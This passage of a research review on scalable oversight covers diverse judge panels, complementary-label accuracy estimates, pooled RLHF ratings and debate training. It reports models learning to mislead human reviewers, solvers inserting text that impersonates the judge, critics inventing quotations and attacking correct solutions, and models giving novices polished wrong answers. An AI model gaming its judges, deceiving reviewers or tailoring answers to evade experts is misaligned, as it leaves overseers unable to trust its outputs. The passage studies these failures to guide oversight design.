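| Three copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
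| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The gain for seven diverse judges was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), while the change for three was not. In these panels, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. Different models miss different things, so a judge in a diverse panel is more likely to encounter an argument that it didn't learn in training.

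The researchers changed the models and the invented backgrounds together, so we can't tell which was responsible. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels, so it isn't clear that discussion was necessary. Diverse panels started with higher accuracy, partly because some of the models held less firmly to the false beliefs they were given. All the panels contained judges of roughly comparable ability, whereas a mixture of strong and weak models would be closer to a panel of cardiologists and students.

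### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these panels require judges who can give a verdict on the whole question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions too broad for any single specialist. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's chest pain but may still be able to rule out the heart. Yin and colleagues call such an answer, which identifies one wrong option, a complementary label.

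Partitioned supervision requires a multiple-choice question with one specialist for each option. For a patient with chest pain, the options might be pericarditis, a blood clot in the lung, acid reflux and a rib injury. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the right answer, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out that one option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

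The developer can use these labels to estimate how often an AI system is right, even where nobody knows the right answer. Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the system's accuracy, and *q* the share of cases with a complementary label in which the system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(*K* − 1). It therefore avoids the ruled-out option with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Adding the two cases gives

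*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1) = (*A* + *K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives the estimator

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, this is *A* = 3*q* − 2. Suppose specialists ruled out one diagnosis for each of 300 patients, and the AI system avoided it for 270 of them. Then *q* = 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70%. A system with that accuracy is right on 210 patients and wrong on 90. It should choose the excluded diagnosis for a third of the 90, or 30 patients, and avoid it for the other 270.

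This estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, because multiplying *q* by three also multiplies its random error by three. For the 300 patients, the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the developer knew all the right answers. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary labels takes (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*)*n* complementary ones, or about 1,160 in this case. That number grows quickly as the options increase and the system's accuracy falls. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 complementary labels to match each ordinary one.

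Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on standard benchmarks. They also combined it with a smaller set of ordinary labels, giving more weight to whichever estimate was more precise. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the combined estimate of the small model GPT-5 nano's accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.7% on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, both figures were 78.0%. On GPQA, where they used only 120 ordinary labels, the combined estimate was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% on the full set. Most of that error came from the ordinary labels, which alone gave an estimate of 64.2%.

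The results were weaker on assigning Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, a task closer to the paper's motivation. On the original small dataset, complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8% for the system, with a standard error of about 16 points, too large to be useful. Combining them with ordinary labels reduced the standard error to 6.5 points, only slightly better than the 7.1 points for ordinary labels alone. On a much larger set of medical abstracts with five disease categories, the combined estimate was 69.7%, with a standard error of less than one point.

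The researchers also used the labels to guide a search for better AI workflows, which are arrangements of several model calls and instructions. On GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts, the workflows they found outperformed a range of hand-designed ones. For each search method, they tried both the raw value of *q* and the corrected estimate, and reported whichever did better on validation data.

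The researchers generated every complementary label in these experiments from the known answers instead of asking real specialists, so no label was wrong. A real cardiologist might fail to recognise an unusual case of pericarditis and rule it out. If specialists made this mistake in 10% of the cases that belonged to them and made no other errors, the estimate for the system that is right 70% of the time would fall to about 64%, and the developer would blame the AI system for the specialists' errors. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to existing methods for noisy and biased complementary labels.

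The method also estimates only average accuracy, not whether a particular answer is right. For a single important case, the developer could ask all four specialists and infer the answer if three said no. That works only if the true cause is on the list and within a specialist's field. Many difficult problems have no such list, although Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could narrow down a software fault by ruling out their own components.

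### Weighting, routing or discussion

Weighting requires the developer to know the most about the judges. The developer needs to know how accurate each judge is on this kind of question and have some idea of which judges make the same mistakes. It can estimate accuracy from a test or from patterns of agreement, but agreement alone won't show which judges share mistakes. Weighting therefore works best for many similar questions, such as a steady supply of ECGs, where judges build up long records and the developer can mix in cases with known answers.

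Routing sends each question to one suitable specialist, so the developer needs to know which field the question belongs to and who works in that field, but not each specialist's exact accuracy. Suppose a cardiologist is right on 90% of questions about ECGs and 60% of questions about statistics, a statistician has the opposite record, and the two kinds of question are equally common. Both are right 75% of the time overall, so weights based on overall accuracy would be equal and every disagreement would be a tie. Breaking ties with a coin toss would leave the pair right 75% of the time. Sending every question to the right specialist gives 90%, and sending a fifth of them to the wrong one still gives 84%. With separate weights for each field, a vote between these two would always follow the relevant specialist, so it would give the same verdicts as routing but require two judgments per question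 instead of one.

This differs from the routing that Jain and colleagues tested, which used the AI system's confidence to decide whether to ask a person at all. Choosing which person to ask is attractive when debates depend on a few small questions, because one specialist can then settle many debates. But some questions span several fields, and a dishonest debater could phrase a statistical dispute so that it looks like a cardiological one. Credentials are also only a rough guide to accuracy, since the average cardiologist misreads one ECG in four. Partitioned supervision needs the same map of fields as routing, but each specialist's task is easier because they only have to recognise what does not belong to their field.

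Discussion requires no prior knowledge of the judges, because they can work out for themselves who knows what. It can work only if they know different things and can recognise a good reason. Carro and colleagues' human judges had nothing different to contribute, and their uniform AI panels seem to have responded more to numbers than to reasons. A cardiologist and a statistician discussing a drug trial would be a much better test. But a student with the right answer might defer to a senior colleague who is wrong, and the group would lose its only correct vote.

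Discussion also removes the independence that weighting relies on. If one confident student persuades four others, their five matching votes provide roughly as much information as one, but the optimal rule would still count them as five. A developer can therefore record every judge's verdict privately before anyone talks, use those verdicts for voting and for estimating skill, and then hold discussions only on cases where specialists disagree.

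## What does a model learn when its judges differ in skill?

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges on fixed material, so the judges' decisions could not change the debates or advice they saw. In training, each verdict changes the model that produces the next output. A mistake that would lead to one wrong verdict in an experiment can teach the model to keep doing whatever triggers the mistake, because doing so earns reward.

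### How pooled approval becomes a reward

If the reward model in RLHF, which predicts ratings, is trained without information about who gave each rating, it learns the average approval of the whole pool of raters. Suppose 70% of novices and 90% of experts approve a correct answer, while 95% of novices and 20% of experts approve a polished wrong one. If *n* is the share of novices, the pool's approval rate is 0.90 − 0.20*n* for the correct answer and 0.20 + 0.75*n* for the wrong one.

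| Novices in the pool | Approval of correct answer | Approval of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 76% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 95% |

The two rates are equal when the novice share of raters, *n*, is 0.70/0.95, or about 74%. Above that, training favours the wrong answer. The wrong answer has a 25-point advantage among novices and a 70-point disadvantage among experts, so 2.8 novices cancel out one expert. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would make the estimates of the two rates more precise without changing which is higher.

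Small differences in approval can have large effects. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under this penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where *r* is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.02 and the model starts by giving the correct answer 90% of the time and the polished wrong one 10% of the time, training raises the share of correct answers to 98% when 70% of the judges are novices, but lowers it to 31% when 80% are.

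In the second case, average approval rises from about 75% to 78% while accuracy falls sharply. A developer who monitored only approval would think training was working.

The developer could give experts' ratings more weight. In a pool with 90% novices, each expert's rating would have to count more than 3.2 times as much as a novice's. But the 74% threshold depends on a particular wrong answer, and training pushes the model toward wrong answers that earn higher ratings. If the model finds one that novices like just as much and 60% of experts accept, the threshold falls to 55%.

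The model may also learn to give different raters different answers. If the wording of a question reveals how much the rater knows, the model can give experts the correct answer and novices the polished wrong one. In a pool split evenly between them, this would earn 92.5% approval, compared with 80% for always being correct. Giving experts more weight doesn't remove the incentive, because only novices rate the answers that novices receive. The developer would need experts to rate some of those answers too.

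### Do models really learn to mislead their reviewers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models on reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS. Human reviewers had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing reviewers but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The time limit stood in for a lack of skill, so the study doesn't show how much less a specialist with plenty of time would have been misled.

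Training a model on reviewers' approval could make human review less effective even if it reduces the number of errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this training leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 45 remain, and 40 of those are subtle. Reviewers would catch 28% of the remaining errors, compared with 55% before.

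The same problem appears without human raters. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained on AI verdicts without a known right answer. The method assumes that those verdicts track correctness, but Zhou found that they don't. Replacing a mixed pool of people with a consistent AI judge therefore removes the disagreement between raters but still leaves errors that the model can exploit.

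### Judge hacking and the case for juries

A debater can also exploit a judge by influencing which question the judge has to answer. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses this in debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris described debaters steering arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". A limit on the judge's average error rate, like the ε in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, doesn't prevent such exploitation if training leads debaters to the questions the judge gets wrong.

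Juries help when their members make different mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that novices get 10% of leaf questions wrong and experts 1%, and that a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 20 leaf questions. The table gives the chance that the judge or jury majority would get at least one of the 20 wrong. In the rows with shared errors, half of each novice's mistakes are ones that all the novices make. Experts' errors are independent in every row.

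| Judge or jury | Chance of an exploitable error |
|---|---|
| One novice | 88% |
| Five novices, independent errors | 16% |
| Five novices, shared errors | 65% |
| One expert | 18% |
| Two novices with shared errors, one expert | 67% |
| Two experts, one novice | 4% |

Five novices with independent errors are slightly safer than a single expert. If the novices share the same errors, adding more of them cannot bring the risk below 64%. Adding one expert to two such novices barely helps, because the novices outvote the expert on the questions the debater would choose. A jury that seems diverse may therefore be easy to exploit if most of its members learned the subject in the same way.

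Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to design such juries, including whether to rely on members' stated confidence, let them discuss the case or include AI models. Carro and colleagues' panels offer some early evidence on these questions, but their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the experiment measured how panels did on average. But Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how a jury does on the worst claim a debater can reach.

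### Training with an opponent

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments have used debaters that weren't trained to debate. An early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, using two-answer questions from QuALITY. The debaters had assigned sides, so the study couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose the right answer.

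Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the standard baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

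In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the baseline (72.6%) and a model trained directly on the right answers (77.3%). Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

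Some of the delay in hacking may just reflect slower learning, because in debate the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and trained the solver on only half of each batch. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts worsened fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. The solver trained with the weakened judge and a reply was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a single critique. The standard judge gained nothing from the reply. This suggests that less skilled judges need a longer exchange,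 although the study compared only two versions of one AI judge.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations, falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and used capital letters and bold type for emphasis. Instructions didn't prevent such behaviour. Even with the standard judge, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected them.

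Preliminary runs without a word limit went much worse. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. In an accompanying post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy would collapse. Verbosity was also one of the manipulations that Liu and colleagues tried on human judges. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. But the limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error, especially to a novice, who is more likely than an expert to need a longer explanation.

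### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found more severe judge hacking in a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on fairly hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate improved the solver's accuracy more than a version without a critic did, but less than training on the right answers did. However, in the longer of their two debate protocols, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

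The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer protocol, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers attribute this to the game's rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. With a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same pattern developed more slowly and was less severe.

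A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is now wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a related argument that accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejection only withholds a reward. But rejecting right answers is less harmful only as long as they still earn more than wrong ones. In the pooled example, the polished wrong answer wins partly because the novices reject 30% of correct answers.

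Wells and colleagues are cautious about their results, which come from a single random seed and from prompts they had refined more for debate than for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and that its reasoning had been limited to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words). Kenton and colleagues' model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The two studies therefore don't necessarily conflict about whether debate can help, and they agree that a critic will exploit the judge if the rules allow it.

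It is somewhat unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than the baseline, but Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the best. Selecting from ten was enough to raise accuracy by 20–40% and to produce judge hacking in some cases. Kenton and colleagues summarise the results by saying that adding critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

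Better debate rules may not be enough either, because a proof that honest play is the best strategy doesn't show that models will learn it through ordinary training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator games, the type of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models often learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information.

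### Modelling who gave each judgement

A developer can keep track of who gave each rating. RLHF systems usually treat all feedback as if it came from the same source, but as Daniels-Koch and Freedman described in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), its reliability depends on who gave it and whether that person knows the relevant part of the task. They added these differences in expertise to an existing RLHF benchmark and explored ways of choosing which questions to ask which teachers.

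A standard model of such teachers assumes that each answer has a true value *r*, and that a teacher prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

β measures a teacher's reliability, and a teacher with β = 0 guesses at random. If answer A is better than answer B by one unit, a teacher with β = 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time and one with β = 3 prefers it 95% of the time. An equal mixture of the two would prefer A 79% of the time. A system that used β = 3 for everyone would then estimate the difference at only 0.44 units. If novices rated most of the medical answers and experts most of the legal ones, the system would underestimate how much quality matters in medicine.

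Later work lets the system decide whom to ask. *Active teacher selection for reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) allows teachers to differ in reliability and cost. Its method chooses when to ask for feedback and from whom, and it outperformed simpler strategies on paper recommendation and vaccine testing problems. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett and colleagues, 2023) found that the less reliable teacher is often more informative. A reliable teacher with β = 10 almost always prefers the better answer, whether it is better by one unit or two, so those preferences reveal little about the size of the difference. A less reliable teacher with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A system that knows this teacher's β can therefore use many comparisons to estimate how much better the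 answer is.

This helps mixed pools only if novices' errors are random. These models usually assume that β is at least zero, so the worst teacher is one who guesses. The novices in the pooled example prefer the polished wrong answer, which would require a negative β on that question. A system that treats them as merely unreliable would still count their approval as weak evidence for that answer.

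A simpler solution is to predict novices' and experts' approval separately and train the model only on the experts' predicted approval. In the pooled example, this restores the correct answer's lead of 90% to 20%, no matter how many novices there are. But it depends on experts having rated enough outputs like those the model now produces. As training changes the outputs, predictions based on old ratings become less reliable, so the developer has to keep collecting new expert ratings.

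### Can an opponent protect a weak judge?

The case for relying on an opposing critic is that it can adapt as the model finds new tricks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit that source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something in the process prevents it. If so, even very good experts would not be enough on their own. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because the developer deploys only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate.

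The opposing view is that a critic can't correct an error unless it can get the judge to recognise it. Kenton and colleagues' own results give this view some support. When they gave a critic the right answers during training, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

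Errors that judges share may also be especially easy for a model to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics, possibly because the same flaw in a judge works on many questions while a mathematical technique helps with only a few. A belief shared by most novices in a pool could be just as reusable.

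The pooled example shows what a critic has to achieve. Suppose 80% of the raters are novices and the critic changes only the novices' verdicts, since experts can check the answers themselves.

| | Novices approve correct answer | Novices approve wrong answer | Pool approves correct answer | Pool approves wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| Novices can check the criticism | 60% | 50% | 66% | 44% |
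| Novices can't check the criticism | 30% | 55% | 42% | 48% |

In the last row, novices can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the critic lowers their approval of both answers by 40 points. The pool accepts far fewer wrong answers, but the wrong answer still earns more than the correct one and the threshold remains 74%. The critic helps only if it lowers approval of wrong answers more than approval of correct ones.

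The evidence favours using an opposing debater when the judge can check the disputed point, as the AI judges often could in mathematics. When the judge can't, as when the student has to assess the shape of an ST segment, training will reward whichever assertion sounds better to students. None of these training experiments used a pool of people with different levels of skill, so it isn't clear how often disputes between strong debaters would depend on points that novices can't check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect in subjects without clear right answers.

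Developers can watch for this during training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that preference-based training can be part of oversight only if someone audits approval against independent measures of how well the overseers are doing. For a mixed pool, a developer could regularly insert questions with known answers and record how often each group approves correct and wrong outputs, with and without the critic. The wrong outputs should come from the latest version of the model, because those written before training won't reflect what it has since learned about its judges. If novices' approval of wrong answers starts to overtake their approval of correct ones, the developer can stop using their ratings to reward answers to that kind of question before the habit spreads.
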